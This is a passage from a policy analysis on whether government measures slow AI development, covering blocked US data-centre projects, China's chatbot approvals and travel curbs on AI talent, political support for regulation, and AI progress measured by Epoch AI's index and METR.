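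By Ferguson's count, 48 projects worth $156 billion were blocked or delayed in 2025. That sum is about a fifth of the $764 billion that the largest American technology companies expected to invest in 2026. The effect on computing capacity is less clear because it depends on whether the $156 billion includes chips. If it covers only buildings and power equipment, at about $12 billion per gigawatt, the projects would have supplied 13 gigawatts. If it also covers chips, at a total of about $40 billion per gigawatt, they would have supplied just under four. Even the lower estimate equals the combined capacity of several of the largest sites now operating.

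The loss to AI development must be smaller than that total, which includes projects that builders only postponed and projects meant for ordinary cloud services. Builders can often find another county, perhaps with cheaper land or more welcoming politicians. But a company that needs a year to find a new site and grid connection still loses that year on the project. If many counties refuse at once, the search takes longer.

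Local refusals to host data centres bind the companies that want to build them and can delay AI development as well as deployment, which few other American measures do. But people who object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills may be satisfied if the company pays for its own power station. President Trump has said AI companies will support the communities that host their data centres, for instance by helping schools. If such offers work, communities could stop refusing data centres even if they remain just as worried about AI.

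### China's approvals and travel limits

China reviews many AI services before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The rules require the service's answers to respect "core socialist values". Baidu, the country's largest search company, presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August.

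This approval system is binding and has delayed releases, including Ernie's by more than five months. It does not restrain development, because the rules exempt models not offered to the public in China. Approval has also become more routine, and the regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025.

In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that China now required leading AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their travel plans. The list includes founders, researchers and executives, whom officials choose for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies in this way, but including private firms was unusual.

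Manus, an AI company that started in China and then moved its headquarters to Singapore, agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. The Chinese government investigated the deal and demanded that Meta undo it. During the investigation, the government reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, even though the company had moved.

China intends these measures to keep valuable people and knowledge in the country, so that it can catch up with the United States in AI, or at least keep others from benefiting. They might accidentally slow Chinese AI instead. Companies may find it harder to recruit people who want an international career, and young engineers may leave before they become important enough for the list. Researchers who cannot travel also lose contact with foreign colleagues, and losing such contact reduced the output of American scientists with Chinese partners.

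A government that wanted to halt AI development could use the same tools to keep its researchers from moving to a country that still allowed it. China's approach suggests that a state can make such moves rarer, but only by taking away the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong. The state would also have to impose the limits before its researchers left.

### Whether governments want stronger rules

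The July letter from AI company employees and Amodei's September essay suggest that many people in the industry would accept slowing down if their rivals had to as well.

In a CBS News poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought federal policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately, and a majority expected AI to take away jobs. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in the *Financial Times* cited by Uuk. Politicians therefore have some reason to act. But these worries may have little to do with frontier AI, as Koonin says of opposition to data centres, and voters could accept retraining programmes or cheaper power instead of regulation.

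Any new federal law would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. His administration has not been entirely consistent. Officials took one of the most capable models offline, and a few weeks later, in the summer, his CIA director compared such models to nuclear weapons. Yet Trump dismisses fears of an AI takeover and wants American companies to outpace China. So far he has supported intervention when officials could point to a specific danger from hackers.

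Opponents of regulation have a $125 million political action committee and access to the White House. The access may matter more than the money, since one telephone call apparently ended months of negotiation over the May order. But the order returned within two weeks, so such victories may not last.

Other governments mostly want common rules. Virkkunen told the *Financial Times* that the EU was pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international board to keep AI stable. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said humans must always keep control of AI and promised to seek an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

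None of these calls is binding yet. Britain has an institute that tests frontier models, but it relies on developers' cooperation, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A country with few frontier developers could restrain little by acting alone, so it gives up little by waiting. The United States and China could do much more, but each fears falling behind the other. When Amodei proposed a slowdown, the state newspaper *China Daily* reasonably objected that a safety framework without China would not be global, but this was not an offer to join one.

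### The pace of AI progress under these measures

AI has continued to advance quickly despite this government activity. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, ahead of that trend.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the estimate.

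These measures do not show that governments cannot slow AI, because hardly any of them could have slowed its development. The exceptions are the export controls on chips and the local limits on data centres, though nobody designed the local limits for that purpose. A law that requires a company to report its risks, for example, may work as intended without delaying any model.

The interruptions were also too short to show up in the figures. Even if the suspension of Fable 5 had stopped all AI progress worldwide for 19 days, the best score would have been only about 0.7 points lower, given a growth rate of 14 points a year. A single model raised Epoch AI's record by five points, so nobody could have detected such a small effect.

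Investment in AI has grown enormously over the same period, which could hide even a much larger effect. If local refusals had delayed the industry by two months while extra investment moved it ahead by six, an observer would see AI speeding up and might decide that the refusals had done nothing. Separating the two effects would require a comparison, for example between companies that lost sites and similar companies that did not.

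The pace of AI progress creates a problem for the way governments make rules. New York's legislature passed its law in June 2025, but it takes effect about 18 months later. Even if progress only continued at its earlier rate, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 21 points in that time, about four times the jump that Fable 5.2 made. The June 2026 directive, by contrast, took effect within hours, but officials gave Anthropic no detailed reasons and used a law written for exports. A government that wanted to restrain development would have to act faster than New York did and have a clearer legal basis than Washington had in June.
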